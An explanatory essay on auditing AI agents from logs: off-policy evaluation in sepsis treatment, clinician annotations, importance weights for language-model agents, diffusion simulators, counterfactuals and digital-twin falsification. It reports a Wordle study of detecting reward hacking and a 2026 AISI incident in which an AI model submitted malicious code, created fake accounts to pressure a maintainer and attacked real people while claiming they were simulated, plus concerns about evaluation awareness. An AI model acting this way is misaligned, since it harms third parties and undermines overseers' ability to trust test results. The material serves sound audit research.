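Kalimouttou and colleagues took confounding more seriously than the earlier sepsis studies. They looked for effects that should not exist, such as whether following the rule appeared to influence if a patient died in an odd or an even time block. They also calculated E-values, which measure how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain a result away. If a treatment appears to multiply the risk of death by $r<1$, then

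$$E=\frac1r+\sqrt{\frac1r\Big(\frac1r-1\Big)}.$$

About 41% of patients in the 227 hospitals died. At that rate, an odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a relative risk of very roughly 0.85 to 0.9, which gives an E-value of about 1.5 to 1.6. A hidden cause could account for the whole benefit if it were about one and a half times as common among patients treated according to the rule and lowered the risk of death by a similar factor. Both conditions seem plausible in intensive care.

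### How the estimates compare with trials

Neither Komorowski and colleagues nor Kalimouttou and colleagues compared their estimates with the outcomes of new patients treated under the learned policy. The nearest available comparison is with trials of the same drugs. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians who read AI studies, cites pooled trials in which vasopressin and similar drugs gave a relative risk of death of 0.95 (confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04). It calls the benefit in OVISS greater than expected and advises caution. The estimate from the logs lies near the favourable end of that interval, so the two do not clearly conflict.

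Those trials mostly tested whether to use vasopressin, while OVISS examined when to start it. But one of them, VANISH, started it early. According to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, patients in VANISH began vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.16, slightly below the 0.20 at which the OVISS rule would start. Fewer of them needed kidney replacement therapy. However, The Bottom Line's critical appraisal of the study, *OVISS*, notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis had not shown a significant reduction in deaths.

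A more direct test of timing was run in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial* describes how hospitals switch between starting vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches 0.1 and starting it at 0.4. The higher threshold is close to what the doctors in the OVISS data did, and the lower one starts vasopressin even earlier than the OVISS rule. In October 2026, Europa Press' *Sepsis* (2026) reported that researchers at Intermountain Health in Salt Lake City had found no improvement in survival from giving a septic shock drug earlier. This appears to be the VASSPR result.

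If so, the estimate from the logs was 19% lower odds of death, but the trial found no benefit. The trial result doesn't refute the OVISS rule, which chooses a starting time for each patient instead of using one threshold. Doctors in the trial could also depart from the assigned strategy, which would make any real difference harder to detect. Still, the result is evidence against a simple reading of OVISS, that starting vasopressin earlier saves lives. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* discusses a separate 2025 study of public databases and concludes that the severity of shock matters more than any fixed time limit.

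Researchers have also run trials that bear on the AI Clinician's general advice, which was, on average, to give less fluid and more vasopressors. ARISE FLUIDS, appraised by Morgenstern (2026), randomly assigned patients with sepsis either to less fluid and early vasopressors or to more fluid. A trial like this can test the general advice but not the policy itself, which recommends different doses for different patients.

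Before a learned policy affects anyone, a hospital can run it silently, on live data but without showing anyone its advice. This would reveal some faults that tests on old records miss. For example, the AI Clinician's records listed each laboratory result under the time the sample was taken, so the policy sometimes used values that doctors had not yet received. A silent run cannot show whether following the advice would save lives, because patients still get their usual treatment.

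If doctors do see the advice, the policy in use is the software and the doctor together. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* studied this combination by showing doctors the AI Clinician's advice in 24 patient scenarios. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) also examined how clinicians respond to such advice. These experiments can show how advice changes doctors' choices, but they produce no patient outcomes to compare with the estimate from the logs.

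Researchers are preparing larger tests. MedPath's *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock* lists a Cleveland Clinic pilot that uses the electronic record system to randomise patients to early or usual vasopressin. The pilot mainly aims to test whether the software can create two groups that start vasopressin at different times. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the OVISS team plans to use its model in clinical settings before offering it nationally. If the team randomises who receives the advice, it can check its estimate directly.

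### Asking clinicians about treatments nobody gave

*Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (Tang and Wiens, 2023) proposes a middle option between evaluating a policy from logs alone and testing it in a trial. Clinicians read logged cases and estimate what would have happened if the patient had received a different treatment. These annotations can fill gaps where a treatment is rare or missing in the logs. The method estimates the policy's average outcome, not what would have happened to a particular patient.

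Adding each annotation to the log as an extra episode distorts the mix of patients. Suppose half of all patients will go to hospital whatever the agent does, and the other half never will. The log contains one patient of each kind, and the agent renewed both prescriptions. A clinician annotates only the case of the patient who went to hospital, and correctly says that a referral would also have ended in a hospital stay. If the auditor adds this annotation as a third episode, two of the three episodes end in hospital and the estimated hospitalization rate is 67%, although the true rate is 50% under any policy.

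Tang and Wiens instead give each patient a total weight of one, which the real outcome and the annotations share. The first patient then counts once and the estimate returns to 50%. When annotations exist for every other action and all the weights are equal, the estimate for a patient in situation $s$ who received action $a$ is

$$\hat v=\pi_A(a\mid s)\,r+\sum_{a'\neq a}\pi_A(a'\mid s)\,g_{a'},$$

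where $r$ is the real outcome and $g_{a'}$ is the annotation for action $a'$. The average over patients is unbiased if the annotations are right on average. The logged policy need not have taken every action that the new policy might take, as long as clinicians have annotated the missing ones.

In longer episodes, each annotation has to predict the outcome if the patient received a different treatment now and the new policy made every later decision. Clinicians would find it easier to assume that usual care continues, so Tang and Wiens also tested annotations of that kind, with and without an adjustment from a learned model. They used 50 sets of 1,000 patients from the sepsis simulator of Oberst and Sontag, where scores run from −1 to 1:

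| Method | Typical error | Effective sample size | Policies correctly judged better or worse than the logged one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs alone | 0.113 | 77 | 77% |
| Annotations added as extra episodes | 0.128 | 207 | 50% |
| Shared weights, ideal annotations | 0.013 | 994 | 96% |
| Shared weights, annotations assume usual care | 0.070 | 994 | 87% |
| The same, adjusted with a learned model | 0.028 | 994 | 90% |

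With logs alone, about a third of the policies that were worse than the logged policy looked at least as good as it. Adding the annotations as episodes without correction increased the overall error, even though the annotations were perfect. The correction greatly reduced the error, but the best result is partly a result of the experiment's design, because the ideal annotations came from the values the method was trying to estimate. No clinicians took part in the experiment.

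Random mistakes by clinicians had little effect on the estimates in the simulations, but shared mistakes are more serious. The new renewal policy refers everyone with an old blood test, so for the 38,000 of 40,000 patients who had a renewal, $\pi_A(a\mid s)$ is 0 and the estimate is just the annotation. If clinicians generally overrate referrals, the audit will overstate their benefit. The auditor can test for this by asking clinicians to predict the outcomes of some of the 2,000 patients who were referred, without telling them what happened.

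The method also takes a lot of work. Annotating every untaken action for the AI Clinician's Boston patients would require more than five million judgements. Tang and Wiens suggest training a model to fill in missing annotations, and recommend collecting annotations only after a policy has passed all checks on existing records. For an agent with one main decision and two options, annotating a sample of a few hundred cases may be manageable.

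### Lessons for other agents

Small effective samples are a problem for any agent that acts over many steps. Gottesman and colleagues conclude in their guidelines that logs are better suited to refining existing practice than to discovering new treatments. The renewal agent's new policy is such a refinement, since it changes one decision and the old agent already made 2,000 referrals at random. An auditor evaluating a completely redesigned agent would face a problem closer to that of the sepsis researchers.

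The no-drug policy also suggests an easy precaution. Before trusting an estimate for the new renewal policy, the auditor can use the same method to evaluate a policy that is clearly bad, such as renewing every prescription without asking any questions. If the bad policy scores well, something is wrong with the method or the logs.

Some of the difficulties are specific to hospital records. A software agent's log can include the full input and the action probabilities. It can also record events in order, so an auditor doesn't have to work with four-hour summaries.

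In other respects, hospitals are the easier case. They know which patients died during their stay, while the operator of a renewal agent may never learn of a hospital admission. Medicine also has decades of randomised trials against which to judge a surprising estimate. Because others had already tested vasopressin on patients, *ABC'S of AI* could identify the benefit in OVISS as larger than expected. Few auditors of newly deployed agents will have comparable evidence.

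## Applying the methods to language-model agents

The AI Clinician chose from 25 dose combinations. A language-model agent writes text, which the software around the model turns into an action, such as a web search or a renewed prescription. Nobody can list every text the model might write, and many different texts lead to the same action. This makes importance weights hard to calculate even when the logs are complete.

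### Many wordings for one action

Suppose the old renewal agent words its referrals in two ways. For patients with an old blood test, it writes "refer to a clinician" 4.9% of the time and "send for clinical review" 0.1% of the time. The new version always refers these patients, but its rewritten prompt makes it use the shorter wording 10% of the time and the longer one 90% of the time. The auditor can base the importance weights on the exact wording or on the action:

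| Wording in the log | Patients | Weight by wording | Weight by action |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Refer to a clinician" | 1,960 | 2.04 | 20 |
| "Send for clinical review" | 40 | 900 | 20 |

Both sets of weights give an unbiased estimate, and the patients' treatment is the same in both cases. But if the auditor weights by wording, 40 patients represent 36,000 of the 40,000, and the effective sample size of the whole log falls from about 11,600 to about 300.

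The auditor should therefore add up the probabilities of all the texts that lead to the same action. Liu and colleagues write the probability of action $a$ after history $h$ as

$$\pi(a\mid h)=\sum_u \tilde\pi(u\mid h)\,\Gamma(a\mid h,u),$$

where $\tilde\pi(u\mid h)$ is the chance that the model writes text $u$, and $\Gamma$ is the chance that the software turns $u$ into $a$. They consider the sum intractable for a model that can write anything. In their own tests of importance sampling, they instead used the probability that the model writes the name of the logged action word for word, which leaves out every other wording.

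For an agent with only a few actions, the auditor can give the model the same logged input many times and count how often it refers the patient. The auditor can do this without token probabilities (the model's probability for each word-piece), which providers of closed models may withhold, but still needs access to the old model. Liu and colleagues list deleted models among the practical obstacles. The auditor also needs many samples to estimate the probability of a rare action. With 1,000 samples, the estimate of a true 5% probability could easily fall anywhere from 3.6% to 6.4%, which would put the weight between 16 and 28 instead of at 20.

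Different wordings can safely be treated as the same action only if people and software respond to them in the same way. If the phrase "send for clinical review" frightens some patients into stopping their tablets, for example, the wording has to be counted as part of the action.

Logs often mix several versions of an agent. Liu and colleagues treat the logged policy as unknown because their logs may come from different models, prompts and settings. An auditor who knows which version produced each episode can use that version's probabilities. The logs Liu and colleagues used were also poorly suited to importance sampling, because the models that produced them always chose the most likely token and so the logs didn't cover any other choice. The calculated weights varied enormously, and one doubly robust estimate was about $6\times10^{20}$ for a score that cannot exceed 1.

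An audit needs an agent's recorded actions and outcomes even when the agent has written down its reasons. In one episode from the simulated web shop, the agent wrote that the results did not match its goal, but it bought the product anyway and received the full score of 1.

### A Wordle experiment with exact probabilities

*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* (2026) avoids most of these difficulties by allowing a language model only 156 actions. In Wordle, a player has six turns to guess a hidden word. After each guess, green tiles mark letters in the right place and yellow tiles mark letters that belong elsewhere. The logged policy was a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, that had learned to play reasonably well. It played 2,000 games and chose a random word 15% of the time, so that every word had a known, non-zero probability.

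The experiment tested whether such logs can reveal reward hacking, in which a policy raises its measured score while getting worse at the real task. The measured score rewarded collecting coloured tiles, yellow more than green, while the true score rewarded solving the puzzle quickly. Seven attempts to produce a hacking policy by reinforcement learning failed, even though the last removed the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The hacking policies in the experiment therefore learned by copying a scripted player that collected tiles.

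The study used the logs to estimate each policy's tile score and then ran the policy to check. The effective sample size is given as a share of the 2,000 games:

| Policy | Effective sample size | Estimated tile score | Tile score in direct runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign variant of the logged policy | 0.64 | 0.397 | 0.385 to 0.401 |
| Trained on the flawed score, but not hacking | 0.48 | 0.396 | 0.382 |
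| Worse player | 0.12 | 0.365 | 0.355 |
| Better player | 0.03 | 0.492 | 0.492 |
| Hacker that seldom solves the puzzle | 0.00 | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| Milder version of that hacker | 0.00 | 0.321 | 0.443 |
| Hacker that solves more puzzles | 0.00 | 0.507 | 0.524 |

The study had set 0.05, or 100 games, as the lowest acceptable effective sample size. Estimates above that threshold were close to the direct results. Some estimates below it were exactly right and one was far off, but an auditor with only the logs could not have told them apart.

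A low effective sample size shows only that a policy behaves very differently from the logged one, not that it is hacking. All three hackers had a value of 0.00, but the better player also fell below the threshold, while the worse player passed. The study tested this further by adjusting a benign policy until its importance weights varied about as much as those of the hacker that solves more puzzles. It then compared six statistics, most of which measure how uneven the weights are. None met the criterion, set in advance, for tracking hacking rather than distance from the logged policy.

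Another measure that looked more promising was the share of a policy's guesses that the logged policy would have made almost only through its random exploration. This share was at most 5% for the benign policies, 12% for the worse player and 15% to 16% for the hackers. However, it was also 12% for a policy that the study first classed as a hacker but reclassified after two repetitions showed almost no change in the true score. The study calls the pattern a candidate, not a detector. It used one small model, one game, one flawed score and a single random seed. A hacker that emerged during reinforcement learning might also stay closer to the logged policy.

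The hacker that solved more puzzles is the most worrying case for an audit. It solved 64.5% of them, compared with 58% for the logged policy, but took longer, so its true score was lower (0.207 against 0.256). Its tile score was higher (0.524 against 0.396), so even a perfect estimate of the tile score would have favoured the hacker. Off-policy evaluation can only estimate the score it is given, so an auditor whose harm score leaves out a kind of harm will not find that harm by improving the coverage or the estimator.

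### Simulating the next observation

When an agent can write anything, exact weights are seldom available. The world model from Liu and colleagues does not need them because it simulates the environment. It is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes the noise in small steps to produce a 64-number summary of the agent's next observation, such as a web page. The model generates all 64 numbers together, which avoids the errors that can build up when a simulator writes an observation one token at a time.

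A simulated episode runs as follows:

1. The simulator takes a starting observation from the logs and converts it to numbers.
2. A small network translates the numbers into a form that the evaluated agent can read.
3. The agent writes its response, and the software turns this into an action just as it would in the real environment.
4. The simulator generates the next observation from noise in 50 steps.
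5. Other networks predict the score and whether the episode has ended. If it has not, the process returns to step 2, for at most 30 turns.

The estimate for a policy is the average over 32 simulated episodes, or 64 in one of the tests. Earlier diffusion methods for robots generated all the states and actions of an episode together. That doesn't work here, because a language-model agent has to read each observation before choosing its next action.

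In step 4, the probability of a candidate observation $o$ after history $h$ and action $a$ is proportional to

$$p(o\mid h)\;\times\;p(a\mid o,h)^{\omega}\;\times\;C(o)^{\eta}.$$

The history factor, $p(o\mid h)$, is how likely the observation is given the history, ignoring the agent's latest action. The action factor, $p(a\mid o,h)$, measures how well the observation fits that action. After a product search, for example, a list of results fits better than a payment page. By Bayes' rule, the two factors with $\omega=1$ give the ordinary prediction of what follows the action, $p(o\mid h,a)$.

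The continuation factor, $C(o)$, brings in the evaluated agent a second time. At full strength it is

$$C(o)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{u>t}\pi_A(a_u\mid h_u)\Big],$$

where the average runs over the ways in which a logged episode might continue from $o$. It is large if the evaluated agent would probably have taken the actions that follow. Calculating this exactly is not feasible, so the simulator looks five steps ahead along one continuation and shifts the observation in the direction that makes those actions more likely for the agent. The agent therefore chooses its actions in the simulation and also influences what it will observe.

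### Good rankings from inaccurate scores

Liu and colleagues tested the method on question answering (HotpotQA), text-based science tasks (ScienceWorld), household chores (ALFWorld) and the web shop (WebShop). Each row of the table covers five versions of one agent, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions replaced by random ones. The two ALFWorld agents come from different rounds of training. A rank correlation of 1 means the estimated order matched the true order.

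| Test | Rank correlation | True scores | Estimated scores | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.90 | 0.07 to 0.17 | 0.36 to 0.51 | 0.34 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.82 | 0.02 to 0.14 | 0.47 to 0.59 | 0.46 |
| ALFWorld, round 1 | 0.67 | 0.00 to 0.15 | 0.54 to 0.55 | 0.48 |
| ALFWorld, round 3 | 0.80 | 0.00 to 0.25 | 0.77 to 0.79 | 0.69 |
| WebShop | 0.90 | 0.03 to 0.09 | 0.46 to 0.48 | 0.41 |

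The estimated scores are of no use for an audit, because guessing zero for all five versions would have given a smaller error in every row. The estimated differences between versions were often wrong too. In the later ALFWorld test, the true score fell by 0.25 as the agent became more random, but the estimates stayed within 0.03 of each other.

The training probably caused part of the overestimate. Successful episodes were rare, so Liu and colleagues repeated them five times in the training data. For ALFWorld, they also weighted the episodes so that successes and failures had about equal total weight. A network that learned only this balance would predict success about half the time, and the estimates for the round 1 agent are close to that. An auditor studying a rare harm might want to rebalance the data in the same way, and would then need to convert the predictions back to real rates.

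The rankings are more encouraging, but the test was easy. The versions of each agent differed only in how randomly they acted, so a method that lowered its estimate as randomness increased would have ranked them almost perfectly. Liu and colleagues found this fault in a standard version of fitted Q-evaluation, which reached a rank correlation of about 0.9 on every test whether or not its estimates were sound. After they corrected it, its average correlation fell to 0.10, while the diffusion simulator averaged 0.82. The simulator also reached 0.81 in a better test, which pooled two differently trained HotpotQA agents to give ten versions to rank.

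With only five versions per test, the results also depend heavily on chance. The correlation of 0.80 for the later ALFWorld agent comes from averaging the estimates of five runs before ranking them. Individually, the runs gave correlations from −0.50 to 1.00. An auditor could not have used fit to the logs to decide which runs to trust, because the researchers found no consistent link between errors on held-out logs and the accuracy of the estimates.

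Two details of the design matter for harm. In the HotpotQA simulator, the only named actions are searching, looking something up and finishing, so it doesn't distinguish one search from another. A simulator of the renewal agent built this way would treat renewing the right drug and renewing the wrong one as the same action. In WebShop, the network that translates simulated pages for the agent was tested on matching a translation to the right page out of eight. It succeeded about 10% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing, so it is unclear what the rank correlation of 0.90 on WebShop measures.

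### Should the agent steer its own simulation?

A real environment's response to an action doesn't depend on which policy chose it. A patient's potassium level after taking a tablet, for example, doesn't depend on what the agent is inclined to do next. The continuation factor breaks this rule. Liu and colleagues argue that it is still exact because, with a perfect simulator and full-strength steering, the simulated episodes follow the alternative policy's true distribution.

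This argument has a gap. Importance weights divide the alternative policy's action probabilities by those of the logged policy, but Liu and colleagues leave out the division because they don't know the logged policy. Suppose the logged policy chose between two actions 80% and 20% of the time, and the alternative chooses each action half the time. Multiplying the logged probabilities by the alternative's, without dividing, gives 0.40 and 0.10, which rescale to 80% and 20%, so the simulation would reproduce the logged policy.

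If we restore the division, the continuation factor becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{u>t}\frac{\pi_A(a_u\mid h_u)}{\pi_L(a_u\mid h_u)}\Big]=1$$

for every candidate observation, provided that the logs have full coverage. A factor that is always 1 has no effect, so the correct calculation contains no steering at all. Liu and colleagues describe the omission as a form of regularisation that keeps the simulation close to the logged data. That may be useful, but it changes how often chance events occur.

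For a harm estimate the change can be serious. Suppose 10% of patients who take a new blood test have dangerously high potassium. Both versions of the agent renew whenever the result is normal. When it is high, the old version stopped the drug half of the time and the new version always does. If the episode ends with that decision, the continuation factor is 1 for a normal result and 0.5 for a high one. The simulated share of high results is then

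$$\frac{0.1\times0.5}{0.9\times1+0.1\times0.5}\approx5.3\%.$$

The simulation makes the dangerous result about half as common only because the two versions handle it differently. An operator is likely to change a policy in the situations where the old one did badly, and full steering would make those situations rarer in the simulation. In other cases the bias could go the other way. The experiments used weaker steering, with $\eta$ rising to at most 0.5, which reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it.

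The action factor can also distort the results. The experiments set $\omega$ to 2, which exaggerates the effect of each action. If patients have a 10% risk of a hospital stay after a renewal and a 6% risk after a referral, and both actions are equally common in the logs, the formula gives 12.4% and 4.5% with $\omega=2$. The benefit of a referral then looks about twice as large as it is.

The best argument for steering is that it helped in the tests. Without it, the rank correlation fell from 0.90 to 0.30 in a single WebShop run, and from 1.00 to 0.90 in ScienceWorld. Steering may compensate for some of a learned simulator's other faults when the goal is only to rank agents. But an auditor who needs a rate of harm should set $\omega$ to 1 and $\eta$ to 0, and report separately how much steering changes the estimate.

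### Holding the agent's luck fixed

Simulation estimates averages, but an auditor may also want to know what the agent would have done in a single logged episode if the situation had been different. For example, would it still have renewed the drug if the patient had mentioned her potassium supplement?

Token-level counterfactuals apply the Gumbel-max model to the agent's output, with a Gumbel number for each possible token at every position in the text. The auditor changes the prompt or the model, then generates the text again using the numbers inferred from the log. As Pona and colleagues point out, this makes the tokens that the agent produced more likely to appear again, because the inference rules out any numbers too low to have produced them. That is reasonable if the tokens mean the same thing before and after the change, but they may not.

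The paper's example is a text adventure in which the player chooses a numbered option. The agent meets a bear in the woods and can face it (1), hide (2) or run away (3). It chooses 2. We then ask what it would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 means facing the lion and options 1 and 3 are cautious. Because the agent hid from the bear, we would expect it to be cautious again, but the token-level method makes it more likely to choose option 2 and face the lion.

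To see how large the effect can be, suppose the model gives options 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40% in the woods, and 35%, 30% and 35% in the jungle:

| In the jungle | Ignoring the bear | Token-level counterfactual | Abstract counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces the lion | 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
| Acts cautiously | 70% | 25% | 87.5% |

The last column uses the method that Pona and colleagues propose, with Gumbel noise attached to the meaning of an action instead of its number. Their abstract counterfactuals describe each action by a feature that keeps its meaning across situations, here whether the agent is cautious. The method has three steps:

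1. Infer the noise from the observed feature. In the woods the agent was cautious, which had a probability of 80%.
2. Use that noise to work out the feature in the new situation, where caution has a probability of 70% before we take the bear into account.
3. Choose an action with that feature, in proportion to the model's own probabilities in the new situation.

For step 3, the probability of action $a'$ in situation $s'$, given the feature $y'$, is

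$$P(a'\mid y',s')=\frac{P(y'\mid s',a')\,P(a'\mid s')}{P(y'\mid s')}.$$

The auditor can estimate all of this by sampling from the model, so the method also works when a provider withholds token probabilities.

Pona and colleagues compared the abstract and token-level methods on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures labelled for unethical behaviour such as dishonesty or physical harm. They report individual scenes but no overall success rate. In one scene, the agent chose option 0, which caused physical harm. When the scene was altered, the abstract method raised the probability of the options that also caused physical harm, while the token-level method raised the probability of option 0 regardless of its meaning. The altered scene also had an extra option. The token-level method had no inferred noise for that option, so the researchers had to set the noise to zero.

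In one free-text experiment, the model GPT-2-XL wrote 250 short biographies and was then altered to write about women instead of men. The person's most likely profession changed in 4% of cases with abstract counterfactuals and 40% with token-level ones. For the emotion expressed in Reddit-style comments, the figures were 2% and 32%. These results show that the abstract method preserves the chosen feature, as designed, but no experiment can test whether its answers are true.

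The choice of feature can even reverse the answer. Suppose the renewal agent renewed a drug for a patient who reported no other medicines, as its guidelines allow. If the feature is "renews the drug", the observed renewal makes it more likely that the agent would also have renewed the drug had she mentioned a potassium supplement. If the feature is "follows the guidelines", and the guidelines require a referral for anyone taking potassium, the observed renewal makes this less likely. An auditor should choose the feature before seeing the results, for the same reason that they should choose the baseline for harm beforehand.

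Both methods cover only the agent's choices, so what happens to the patient afterwards needs a separate noise model. An auditor comparing two policies may not need either method, because they can sample the alternative policy's actions with fresh random numbers. Sharing noise between two models may not be possible if they split text into different tokens.

### Running the agent again from a logged point

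A simpler option is to restore a logged episode at some step and let an agent continue from there. This method keeps everything before the restart but, unlike counterfactual reconstruction, draws new chance events afterwards. It therefore estimates what would usually happen from that point on, not what would have happened with the same luck.

A rare harm will seldom recur in the re-runs, whichever agent the auditor uses. If the logged renewal carried a 2% risk of hospitalization, the patient would stay out of hospital in 98% of re-runs with the old agent. An auditor should therefore always re-run the old agent from the same point for comparison.

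For example, in a 2026 security incident, some of the AI agents doing a hacking exercise set by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), with access to the live internet, targeted real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes the worst case, in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI reports no real-world harm.

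According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran the exercise 122 times across several models, and an agent took unsanctioned action in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts the figure for Mythos 5 at 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, so the model stayed within bounds on the same task about four times out of five. If a developer re-ran the exercise five times with a new model and saw no unsanctioned action, this would be weak evidence of improvement, because Mythos 5 would pass the same test about 31% of the time. The developer would need 13 runs without unsanctioned action to bring that chance below 5%.

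The restart point also affects the result. If an auditor restarts the renewal episode just before the final decision, the new version inherits the old version's questions and the patient's replies. A version that would never have asked about other medicines then benefits from information it would not have had. Restarting from the beginning avoids this, but someone or something has to play the patient. In software, the auditor can often restore the actual environment. If that environment involves no chance, as in the MACHIAVELLI games, only the agent's choices vary between runs, and the auditor needs no noise model for the environment.

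In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used simulated replications of the AISI exercise because repeating it against real people would have been irresponsible. They studied the model's actions and also asked it directly about the limits of its task. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, as it had in the original incident, and gave invalid justifications for this conclusion. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

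An agent may suspect that a re-run is a test and change its behaviour, a problem that doesn't arise with hospital records. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. If awareness is the reason, re-runs will underestimate the harm these models would do in deployment. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a re-run as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, because Mythos 5 reasoned in the same way when its targets were real.

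## Testing an estimate for errors before it is used

Before anyone relies on the estimate that the new renewal policy would halve hospital stays, the auditor should try to prove it wrong. The auditor can sometimes do this with the old agent's logs, but confirming the estimate requires further assumptions because the logs contain no outcomes for actions the agent did not take.

### Why logs can refute a simulator but not certify it

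*Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for digital twins, which are simulators of a real process such as a patient's physiology or a car's behaviour. The paper calls a simulator correct if its outcomes follow the same distribution as the real ones would, for every starting situation and every sequence of actions. A correct simulator therefore has to produce each outcome at the right rate, but it doesn't have to predict any single episode.

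Suppose the old agent took a certain action in 70% of a group of comparable episodes. The logs show what followed in those episodes, but not what the action would have led to in the other 30%, where it might have harmed nobody or everyone. A simulator that predicts no harm there would be right in the first case and wrong in the second. The logs would be the same in both cases, so no test based on them alone could show whether the simulator is right.

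An auditor can get around this by assuming no unmeasured confounding, so that the 70% can stand in for similar episodes among the 30%. Cornish and colleagues want a test that works without this assumption, so they look for statements that must be true if the simulator is correct and use the logs to show that some of them are false. Any false statement means the simulator is wrong, whatever the old agent's reasons for its actions, but a simulator that passes may still be wrong in a way the test could not detect. The method assumes only that the logged episodes are independent samples of the same process.

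### Filling in the outcomes nobody saw

The tests build on bounds that the economist Charles Manski published in 1990. Let $p$ be the share of comparable episodes in which the agent took the action, and $m$ the rate of harm among them. Let $u$ be the rate of harm that the action would have caused in the remaining episodes. If the agent had taken the action every time, the rate would have been

$$p\,m+(1-p)\,u.$$

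Nobody knows $u$, but it cannot be lower than 0 or higher than 1. Putting in these two values gives

$$p\,m\;\le\;\text{true rate}\;\le\;p\,m+(1-p).$$

If the agent took the action in 70% of episodes and 4% of those ended in harm, the harm rate if it always took the action has a lower limit of 0.7 × 4% = 2.8% and an upper limit of 2.8% + 30% = 32.8%. A simulator that predicts 1% is therefore wrong, sampling error aside, but predictions of 4% and 30% would both pass.

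The width of the range is $1-p$, so it depends only on how often the logged action matches the one in question. For a score that runs from $y_{\text{lo}}$ to $y_{\text{up}}$ instead of from 0 to 1, the width is $(1-p)(y_{\text{up}}-y_{\text{lo}})$.

In the renewal logs, 38,000 of the 40,000 patients with an old blood test had a renewal, and 1,380 of those went to hospital. The other 2,000 were referred. If all 40,000 had had a renewal, between 3.5% and 8.5% would have gone to hospital. If all had been referred, the range would be 0.05% to 95.05%. An auditor could therefore use the logs to detect a bad simulator of renewals, but almost any simulator of referrals would pass, and referrals are what the new policy adds. The auditor can narrow the range here only because the old agent chose at random which 2,000 patients to refer.

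### Using what happens along the way

Manski's bounds become very wide for long episodes, because few episodes match a whole sequence of actions. Cornish and colleagues narrow them by considering groups defined by what happens during the episode as well as by the starting situation.

Suppose 1,000 patients each need two renewals, with a blood test in between. The agent grants the first renewal to 900 of them, and 600 of those have a normal test result. It then grants the second to 570 patients with a normal result and 30 with an abnormal one. In total, 600 of the 1,000 patients receive both renewals, so Manski's range for the harm from two renewals is 40 percentage points wide.

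Now consider only patients who would have a normal result after the first renewal. The auditor can leave out the 300 with an abnormal result but has to keep the 100 who never had the first renewal, because nobody knows what their result would have been. Of the remaining 700 patients, 570 (81%) had both renewals, so the range is only 19 points wide. If 12 of the 570 went to hospital, the rate lies between 12/700 (1.7%) and (12 + 130)/700 (20.3%).

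In general, the calculation keeps an episode if it meets the group's conditions until the agent's actions first depart from the sequence. Cornish and colleagues prove that no method can give a narrower range without further assumptions. They also prove that, for continuous measurements such as blood pressure, useful limits of this kind exist only for ranges of values, not exact ones.

### A test of simulated patients with sepsis

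Cornish and colleagues tried the method on the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body. They compared it with data from 11,677 sepsis patients at the Boston hospital whose records Komorowski and colleagues had used to train the AI Clinician. The data covered the first four hours in intensive care, with hourly measurements and the same 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors.

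The researchers held out 5% of the patients (583) and used them to decide what to test. They grouped patients by sex, age and whether a measurement was above or below its median, and kept each combination of group and treatments that occurred at least once in the held-out data. For each of the resulting 721 combinations, they tested whether Pulse's average was too low and whether it was too high, for a total of 1,442 hypotheses. They then simulated 26,115 patients and compared them with the 11,094 remaining real ones, using a correction that kept the chance of any false rejection below 5%.

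They rejected 85 of the hypotheses. The paper's text counts ten physiological quantities with rejections, but its tables list nine:

| Quantity | Starting value in Pulse | Rejections, new bounds | Rejections, Manski's bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chloride | Default | 24 of 94 | 1 of 46 |
| Sodium | Default | 21 of 94 | 9 of 46 |
| Potassium | Default | 13 of 94 | 0 of 46 |
| Skin temperature | Default | 10 of 86 | 9 of 46 |
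| Calcium, glucose, carbon dioxide, bicarbonate | Default | 15 of 344 | 2 of 184 |
| Systolic blood pressure | From the patient | 2 of 154 | 0 of 46 |
| Heart rate, breathing rate, diastolic blood pressure | From the patient | 0 of 406 | 0 of 138 |
| Oxygen, mean blood pressure | Default | 0 of 170 | 1 of 92 |

Manski's original bounds led to 22 rejections among 690 hypotheses, a rate of 3.2%. The new bounds led to more rejections and a higher rate, 5.9%.

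Pulse's errors for each quantity all went in one direction. Its values were too low for chloride and skin temperature, for example, and too high for sodium and glucose. A developer can act on a result like this, and a user can stop relying on those outputs.

The results do not show why Pulse was wrong. Users can enter only age, sex, weight, heart rate, breathing rate and two blood pressures, and all but two of the 85 rejections concern quantities that Pulse starts at a default value for every patient. Some of the errors may come from unrealistic starting values rather than from how the simulated body responds to treatment. This matters to an auditor comparing two treatments, because an error in the starting value might largely cancel out in the comparison.

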